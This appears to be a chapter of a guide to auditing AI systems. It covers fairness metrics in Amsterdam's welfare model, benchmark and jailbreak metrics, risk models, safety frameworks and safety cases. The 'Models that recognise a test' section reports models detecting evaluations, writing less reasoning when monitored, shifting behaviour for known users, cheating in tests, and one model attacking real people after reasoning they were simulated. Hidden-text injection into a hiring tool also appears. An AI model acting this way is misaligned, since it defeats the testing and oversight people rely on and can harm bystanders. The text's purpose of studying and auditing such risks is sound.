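Amsterdam's welfare fraud model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city left out gender, nationality and age, and trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that more than half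 of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

Lighthouse Reports calculated four fairness metrics for the original model:

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
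| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrong flags as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse than Dutch applicants on three metrics but better on the false discovery rate. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so the error rates could not all have been equal for the two groups.

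The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The first model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found roughly the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

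The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among the cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. This almost closed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

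From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

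Lighthouse Reports thinks the flagging threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. With only three months of applications, chance may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, an audit that stopped after the reweighting would have reported that the model met the city's definition of fairness.

Lighthouse Reports also argues that reducing bias under one definition always increases it under another. That claim is stronger than Chouldechova's identity, which only rules out making every error rate equal across groups at once. A more accurate model can reduce several of the gaps between groups at the same time.

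The newsrooms' evidence has limits too. Because of data protection law, the city ran the tests itself and gave the newsrooms only totals. It could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, though Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

Fairness metrics could not address some objections to the project. The consultants Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved it, and its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists three impact assessments. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that equal error rates would not have answered.

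### Scores for general-purpose models

A chatbot has no single task on which to count errors, so evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score describes performance only on those items, and their wording can affect the score more than the choice of model does. In June 2026 AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, reported on RealityTest, which checks whether a system discloses that it is an AI. Among 17 text models, the share of direct questions that led to disclosure ranged from 8% to 92%. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. An auditor who wrote all her questions in one style could easily rank the models wrongly.

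A common metric for safeguards is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the model to do something it should refuse. A low rate can mislead because attackers can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. By the same calculation, an auditor whose 300 attempts all fail can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may succeed more often than they would with independent attempts.

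Another metric is how long experts take to break a safeguard. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of more than 30 systems. According to the government's announcement of it, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The announcement describes this as a 40-fold improvement. The experts still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The metric shows that an attack takes longer than before, but several hours is not much for a determined attacker.

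Tests of dangerous capabilities have a different weakness, which is that a model may be able to do more than it did with the time, tools and instructions it was given. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing it fail every time. Even with ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 7% to 65%.

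A test can also become too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that the uncertainty around the two results is wide because the models had saturated the test suite. When a model completes nearly every task, its score no longer shows how difficult a task it could complete.

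### Models that recognise a test

All of these metrics depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study that measured it on 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The study found that leading models were good at telling tests from real conversations. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

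Many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The article also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

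A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an auditor can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

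*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acted as agents when they ran into a warning or restriction, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective shifted its performance substantially, and telling it a false one shifted it in the opposite direction.

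A small experiment appears to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. The two results may be compatible, because the added line revealed both that the environment was a benchmark and what it measured.

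Models also adapt to the person asking. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports experiments from the non-profit lab Transluce, in which researchers gave Claude models 280 user identities, divided equally among well-known AI figures, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities and ordinary Americans. The tasks, such as grading an answer or estimating the chance of solving a hard problem, had nothing to do with the user.

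The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just predicted, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5 percentage points, and it was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious.

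With 280 identities, a few will stand out by chance, so the researchers tested Askell's name on 24 models. Reported confidence was lower than with ordinary users in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 of them. When the researchers repeated the full test on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, safety researchers' names again produced most of the largest effects, but Askell's ranked only 45th. The pattern therefore seems real, though nobody can yet predict which names will matter for which model.

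Well-known safety researchers are likely to be auditing AI models, so an auditor who logs in under her own name may see slightly different behaviour than the public does. To check for this, she could repeat part of the test under ordinary identities. Reading the model's reasoning may not help, because the latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in fewer than 3% of cases.

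Evaluators can also use a model's test awareness to excuse bad results. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

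### Doing well on a metric without improving

People gamed technical tests long before AI. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal and a 1990s dispute over Sun Microsystems' results on CaffeineMark, a speed test for Java software. Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and cut emissions during it.

An AI developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the benchmark's questions or close copies of them, even if the model gets no better at anything else. This can happen by accident, since published benchmarks end up in the web text that developers collect for training.

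A company can also move a problem to a step that nobody measures. Suppose the hiring tool passes 95% of both men and women but ranks most of the women at the bottom of the recruiter's list. Its impact ratio is 1, but the recruiter may never scroll far enough to see those women.

The tool could also pass by chance. If its true impact ratio is 0.76, a sample of 200 men and 200 women will still show a ratio of at least 0.8 about a third of the time. A company that draws five such samples and reports only the best has a roughly 85% chance of appearing to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

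Unannounced data makes several of these tactics harder. The auditor can write new test cases, keep them secret until the test, and draw a random sample from the system's logs herself. She should replace the cases regularly, because the developer may learn from each round. Even so, a model may still recognise a secret test as artificial. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke failures.

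Stating the uncertainty limits what a company can gain from luck. An auditor could pass the hiring tool only if the whole 95% interval lies above 0.8. A tool with a true ratio of 0.76 would then have less than a 10% chance of passing, even with the best of five samples. But with samples of this size, a tool that treats men and women equally would fail about four times in ten. Failing a tool only if the whole interval lies below 0.8 would instead let many unfair tools through. Larger samples reduce both kinds of mistake. If they are impossible, someone has to decide whether applicants or the company should bear the risk of an unclear result.

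Repeated sampling can catch changes like the one in Amsterdam. Vadlamani and colleagues propose auditing by continuous monitoring, in which the auditor keeps estimating the risk that a system in use has violated a requirement and intervenes when that risk becomes too high. But frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tests a perfectly compliant system every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Sequential statistical methods correct for this by controlling the overall error rate however often the auditor tests.

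The proposal is a position paper, and it leaves the choice of requirement to others. It also acknowledges that once a system is in use, correct answers may arrive late or never. Those answers can be expensive to get because, for example, learning how many errors a fraud model misses requires somebody to investigate people the model did not flag.

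## How does a risk assessment tell auditors what to examine?

Auditors don't have time to test for every way a system might fail, so they have to choose which failures to look for and how thoroughly. They usually start from a risk assessment, which documents what could go wrong, how likely and how bad each failure is, and what the company does about it. Accountants have a long-established method for turning such an assessment into a plan of tests.

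### The audit risk model

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a serious error. It has three components:

- Inherent risk is how prone the accounts are to serious error before anyone counts the company's safeguards, which auditors call controls.
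- Control risk is the risk that those controls neither prevent the error nor catch it in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own tests miss an error that exists.

Auditors often multiply them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, so the auditor can only estimate them. She can lower detection risk by testing more or testing differently. EU rules for audits of large online platforms use the same three components.

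Take the imaginary hiring tool again, whose owner filters out hidden text that tells the model to award a top score. The auditor wants no more than a 5% risk of wrongly reporting that the shortlist is free of this problem. She puts the chance that hidden text would distort the shortlist without a filter at 0.8, and the chance that the filter fails to prevent this at 0.5. Her detection risk may then be

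0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

so her tests may miss the problem one time in eight. Then she discovers that the filter ignores Word documents, and she raises control risk to 0.9. Detection risk now has to fall to 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.07.

This means more work. Suppose she reads a random sample of shortlisted CVs in full, and considers the problem serious if hidden text put at least 5% of the shortlisted CVs on the list. If she reads 41 CVs, her chance of missing a problem of that size is 0.95^41, or about 12%. To reduce that chance to 7%, she has to read 52.

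The auditor also needs evidence for her estimate of control risk. In an example from the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor can tolerate a control that fails up to 5% of the time, and she checks 60 items. If she finds no failures, she may rely on the control. If she finds two or more, she may conclude that the risk of relying on it is too high. A control that actually fails 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of showing no failures in 60 checks, but about a 42% chance of showing two or fewer.

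The same standard has two rules that matter for software. The auditor should ordinarily count an item as a failure if she can't check it, perhaps because the log is missing. Sampling generally doesn't work for controls that leave no documentary evidence, so she has very little to test if a company's safeguards write no logs.

### Why the numbers are rough for AI

The PCAOB warns that the multiplication is not a complete formula, though some auditors find it useful for planning. It is even rougher for AI. Accounting errors are common and measured in dollars, so an auditor can decide to tolerate errors of up to $50,000 in a $1 million account. Nobody has comparable records of how often criminals succeed with a model's help, and people disagree about how to count the harm, so an inherent risk of 0.8 is one person's judgement.

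Multiplying the risks also gives the wrong answer if they depend on each other and the auditor rates each one separately. *Research Summary 2* (Messier and Austen, 2000) reports an experiment in which 124 senior auditors and managers rated inherent risk and control risk in eight cases. The two ratings were correlated, which Messier and Austen take as a sign that auditors know about the dependence and allow for it.

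With AI, the more worrying dependence is between the company's safeguards and the auditor's tests. Suppose her tests miss 12.5% of all the problems that could arise, and the filter also misses every one of these. The filter lets through half of all problems, so her tests miss a quarter of those that get past it. Audit risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10, double her target. This could easily happen if she and the filter's developers have the same idea of what hidden text looks like. It could also happen if the model behaves better whenever it detects a test, since it would then pass the company's tests and hers for the same reason.

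So the model is more useful for comparing risks than for calculating them. An auditor can reasonably conclude that a serious threat with a weak safeguard deserves more of her time than one with a strong safeguard, even if she can't justify the exact numbers.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

To use the audit risk model, auditors need a list of things that could go wrong. Engineers have a method for writing one, called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). A team divides a system into parts or steps and lists the ways each could fail. For each failure, it records the effect, the likely cause and the existing safeguards. The US military published a procedure for FMEA in 1949, and Raji and colleagues included the method in the internal audit they proposed in 2020.

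The team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is how hard the failure would be to notice in time, so a 10 means the company would almost certainly miss it. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

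Here are three invented entries for the hiring tool.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misreads CVs with two columns and scores them near zero | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| The tool sends interview invitations a day late | 4 | 8 | 6 | 192 |
| A leak exposes applicants' disability records | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |

The priority number is the same for losing a job to a formatting error as for getting an email a day late, and it is lowest for the leak. But the ratings behind these numbers are only ranks, so an 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose a lost job costs the applicant €20,000 and the formatting error affects one application in 1,000, while a late email costs €50 and affects one in 20. The expected loss per application is then €20 for the formatting error and €2.50 for the late email, even though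 their priority numbers are equal.

For this reason, carmakers have moved away from multiplying the ratings. A 2019 joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the product with a lookup table of rating combinations that gives the most weight to severity. An auditor who receives an older-style worksheet can sort it by severity and start at the top.

The detection ratings in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) are often the easiest to check. The auditor can submit two-column CVs from obviously qualified applicants and see whether anyone notices the low scores. These ratings describe the company's ability to notice a failure, so they belong under control risk in the audit risk model, where detection risk refers to the auditor's own tests. FMEA is weaker on failures that arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended, and on people who deliberately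 look for gaps.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The developers of the most capable models have to plan for people who search on purpose, and for harms that nobody wants to learn about from experience. Their risk assessments tend to follow a common sequence:

1. A threat model describes who could cause a harm with the model's help, and by which steps.
2. A capability threshold marks the level of ability at which the model would make that threat much more serious.
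3. The developer commits to a safeguard for any model that reaches the threshold.
4. Testers measure how well the safeguard works.
5. Someone estimates the residual risk, which is what remains after the safeguard, and decides whether to accept it.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a way to quantify this sequence in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They work mostly at SaferAI, a French non-profit, and borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They start with a risk tolerance, which is the level of risk a developer must not exceed, preferably stated as a probability and a severity per year. For example, the American aviation regulator accepts fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for airliners. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, and that developers should write down their own until then.

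Developers put the tolerance into practice with two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, most often the model's score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get around them. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet the matching one, and if it can't, the developer must put development on hold. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

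They give a fictional example in which a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The developer must then protect the model to a defined security level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They admit that links of this kind are still hard to establish. They suggest surveying experts in a structured way, for example by asking which tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points.

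### A worked example

The following example is longer, and every number in it is invented. A developer worries that criminal groups will use its new model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. It estimates that 20 groups a year will try, with one attack each. The model's help would raise a group's chance of getting in from 5% to 30%, an increase of 25 points, and one break-in in ten would shut down a hospital. Without safeguards, the model would cause

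20 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5

extra shutdowns a year. The developer's risk tolerance is 0.05, or one extra shutdown in 20 years.

Experts judge that a model gives this much help once it completes half of the attacks in a simulated hospital network, so the threshold for the key risk indicator is 50%. The new model completes 60%. To get from 0.5 to 0.05, the safeguards have to stop nine groups out of ten, so the threshold for the key control indicator is that at most 10% of groups get useful help.

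The developer hires 40 teams of hackers and gives each team a day to get that help from the model. Two teams succeed, a success rate of 5%, which makes the residual risk 0.025 shutdowns a year. That is half of what the developer can tolerate, so the developer releases the model.

An auditor who examines the plan, instead of just confirming that the test took place and that 5% is less than 10%, sees that the test never established that the safeguards meet the threshold, because two successes out of 40 are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. She also sees that the test allowed only a day, while criminals can spend longer. When she repeats the test with 40 new teams and gives them two weeks, ten succeed. This 25% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 41%, so even the lower end is above the threshold. At 25%, the residual risk is 0.125 shutdowns a year,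 two and a half times the tolerance.

Her most important discovery might be a mistake in the threat model. If police records suggest that 60 groups would try, the residual risk is 0.075 even at the developer's own success rate of 5%. No test of the model itself could have revealed this mistake. It helps to vary each assumption and see which one changes the result most.

### What developers' frameworks give an auditor

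Published frameworks follow the sequence but leave out many of the numbers. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve developers with such policies. Campos and colleagues faulted the early ones for lacking a well-defined risk tolerance. Without one, an outsider could only guess from the safeguards how much risk the company was accepting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise expects providers to justify each pair of thresholds with a risk model that explains why the safeguard is enough.

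OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company documents its safeguards in Safeguards Reports, and an internal group then assesses the residual risk. These records let an auditor check whether the evidence supported the company's decision on a threshold, and whether the safeguards were working when the framework required them.

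The timing of an audit matters because a model can cross a risk threshold before it becomes a product. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that a model at this level, with suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. An auditor who started at release would be too late to see whether the safeguards had been in place during training.

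Anthropic's policy has changed more. Since version 3, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required Risk Reports and included rules for outside review of them. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as quantifying risk across all deployed models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the reports for adding transparency but pointed out that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

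The same log shows how a criterion of this kind can go wrong. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, so two auditors could have reached opposite findings. Anthropic settled on the first meaning in version 3.1. In February 2026 it also wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and that the necessary assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore chose to write sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they had crossed the threshold.

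An audited company can also change the standard. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because the company thought more time would make for better tests, and it may be right. When a standard changes, though, an auditor has to record which version applied on the date of each decision, and ask whether the change followed from new evidence about the threat or from difficulty in complying. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too.

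A company may have more than one standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers models subject to laws such as the EU's AI Act. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but may define catastrophic risk differently, so a finding that a model "poses no catastrophic risk" is incomplete unless the auditor names the document she used.

### Safety cases

Thresholds determine when the developer should act, and a safety case must explain why the result is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and divides it into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The developer usually writes the safety case.

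For the hospital example, a short safety case might look like this:

- Scope: the model as customers use it through the company's website.
- Objective: at most 0.05 extra hospital shutdowns a year.
- Arguments: the safeguards stop nine groups out of ten, the company bans the groups that get through, and nobody can steal the model and run it without safeguards.
- Evidence: the test with 40 teams, the records of banned accounts, and a report from security experts who tried to break in.

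The auditor looks for threats that the case leaves out. For example, employees may be using a copy of the model that has no safeguards and is outside the case's scope. She also looks for untested assumptions, such as that a banned group won't return under another name. Finally, she checks whether the evidence is strong enough to support the argument. One day of hacking is weak evidence of what criminals could do in a month, and last year's security report doesn't cover servers the company has added since.

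A long argument can be weak even when each step looks solid. If a case depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. If the argument fails, the auditor has shown that the developer hasn't demonstrated the system's safety, not that the system is dangerous. That failure is a reason to require a better case before the model goes any further.

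The people who write safety cases want them to succeed, and people have died as a result. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the fleet's safety case had missed the danger. Because Nimrods had flown for decades, those involved assumed the aircraft were safe and treated the case as paperwork.

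OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that AI may not allow the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 describes the procedure. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is sound. If someone discovers a problem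 that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause the affected runs.

The dissent report would be one of the most useful documents an auditor could ask for, because it contains the objections of someone who knows the system. But its author still works with the people she criticises, so an auditor should check how often these reports have changed a decision, and be suspicious if they never have.

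### What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave behind

Most organisations that use AI will never write a safety case, but many follow either the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, or ISO/IEC 42001. Both were published in 2023 and apply to a hospital or a bank as much as to an AI developer.

The NIST framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation assigns responsibilities and sets policies. Under Map, it describes the system's purpose and setting and identifies the risks. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks those risks. Under Manage, it decides which risks to act on and how. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics but states requirements for a management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work.

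| | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary guidance without a certificate | Requirements that a certification body can audit |
| Risk assessment | Describe the context, identify risks, choose ways to measure them | Define a repeatable process, carry it out and keep the results |
| People affected | Consider the effects on individuals, groups and society | Assess the consequences for individuals, groups and society |
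| Checking | Involve assessors who did not build the system | Hold regular internal audits and management reviews |
| Useful records | Risk tolerance, test methods and results, risks that nobody can measure, residual risks | Risk treatment plan, list of controls with reasons, audit results, managers' acceptance of residual risks |
| Acceptable level of risk | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |

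Two of these records are worth reading early. The NIST framework calls for an organisation to document the risks it will not or cannot measure, so the auditor gets a list of areas where the company knows it has no evidence. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a "statement of applicability", in which the organisation lists the controls it uses and explains why it included or omitted those in the standard's annex. If the hiring company has left out the control on event logs, the auditor knows before arriving that she may not be able to test the filter by sampling.

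ISO/IEC 42001 gives auditors more dependable records than the NIST framework, because an organisation must produce the documents to keep its certificate, whereas it can adopt as much or as little of the NIST framework as it likes. But neither sets a level of acceptable risk, so a company can meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 while a manager approves a risk that most people would find outrageous. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI, and does not show that any particular system is safe.

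Campos and colleagues propose a risk register that would make an auditor's work even easier. It lists each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, the risk and control indicators, the thresholds that connect them, and an action plan with dates. In the hospital example, the auditor could look up the 10% threshold, ask the owner where it came from, and check whether anyone updated the residual risk after the last test.

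### Does the auditor inherit the company's blind spots?

The company produces all of these documents. An auditor who builds her plan from them will test what the company has already thought of, and the company has an interest in overlooking some risks. Better documents are more tempting to follow. If a risk assessment lists 40 threats with owners and indicators, she can fill her whole schedule with them and never look for threats missing from the list.

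Companies sometimes openly narrow the list of risks. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy so that one of its security standards no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. An auditor testing conformity with that standard would have had no reason to check whether such an insider could steal a model. Other gaps show up only after an incident. Axios links OpenAI's decision to change its safety practices in August 2026 partly to an unreleased model that had breached Hugging Face's systems. A plan that covered only released products would not have included that model.

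Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of only validating those the company chose. They want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI, whether or not the company's policy mentions them. They also warn against judging a whole organisation from tests of one component. For example, a filter that works on the public website may be missing from the version employees use.

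The auditor can write her own threat model before she reads the company's, so that its categories don't shape hers. She can draw on published lists of AI risks, past incidents, and interviews with people whom the system affects. Campos and colleagues add open-ended red teaming, in which testers, including outsiders, attack a system without limiting themselves to a list of risks. In their example, a developer assumes that a model is dangerous only if it learned about pathogens in training, but testers find that it can pick up this knowledge during use by reading long documents.

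Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many threats both have missed. Suppose the company lists 30 threats and the auditor 20, and 12 appear on both. The auditor found 12 of the company's 30, or 40%. If she finds 40% of all threats, her 20 threats imply a total of 50. The lists together contain 38, so about 12 threats are on neither. Software engineers use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many bugs their reviewers have overlooked. It assumes that the two lists are independent and that all threats are equally easy to think of. But both sides will have read the same papers and listed the same obvious threats, so the number they missed is probably higher.

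This answers much, but not all, of the objection. An auditor's threat model has blind spots too, and an outsider with three weeks will know less about the company's servers than the engineers who run them. Auditors should therefore use the company's assessment for what insiders know, but also audit it by asking who wrote it, which threats they considered and dropped, and what evidence they had for each number.

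If an auditor finds a threat that the company's policy doesn't mention, the company hasn't broken its policy. To report the omission, she needs another criterion for how complete a risk assessment must be. Campos and colleagues offer a strict one, which lets a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and only if the developer justifies the omission in writing. Under that rule, the auditor can report a missing threat that has no written justification before she tests anything.

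## How does an internal audit work, stage by stage?

An internal auditor can start work long before a product launches. She can read the first proposal, question the engineers and test early versions while her employer can still change or drop the design. In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed an internal audit that uses this early access. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors take their criteria from the company's own AI principles. Raji and colleagues warn that the work is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", unlike most AI development.

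Company X, an invented consulting firm, serves as the example for the procedure. It builds custom AI and has promised transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client runs photo booths and wants software that takes the picture when the customer smiles. Another wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to real ones that researchers and journalists have studied. The procedure starts after Company X has decided to audit both products and doesn't cover how a company should make that decision.

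### Scoping

The auditors first establish what the product is for and which principles apply to it. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of the principles it means to follow. The auditors also look at similar products, at their own company or at competitors, to see what could go wrong. They do little work on the software itself at this stage.

The auditors produce two documents, a social impact assessment and an ethical review. The assessment describes how the product might change people's lives and how severe the harms could be. An internal board uses it in the ethical review to check whether the product fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in this review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers, after a first assessment,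 whether they might come to regret it.

The worst outcome the auditors foresee for the photo booth is that some customers feel annoyed or excluded, whereas a mistake by the screening tool could break up a family or lead to a child's death. Company X can therefore choose a light audit for the booth and a full one for the screening tool.

### Mapping

Next, the auditors find out who is building the product and how. They record what each person contributed, so they know whom to ask later, and review documents from earlier versions. They also outline how the system's parts fit together, which matters most when the system combines several models.

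Much of this stage consists of interviews. One engineer may have a good reason for choosing a dataset and another for choosing a model, yet the two choices together can cause a failure. Interviews can also reveal concerns that the team's metrics don't cover.

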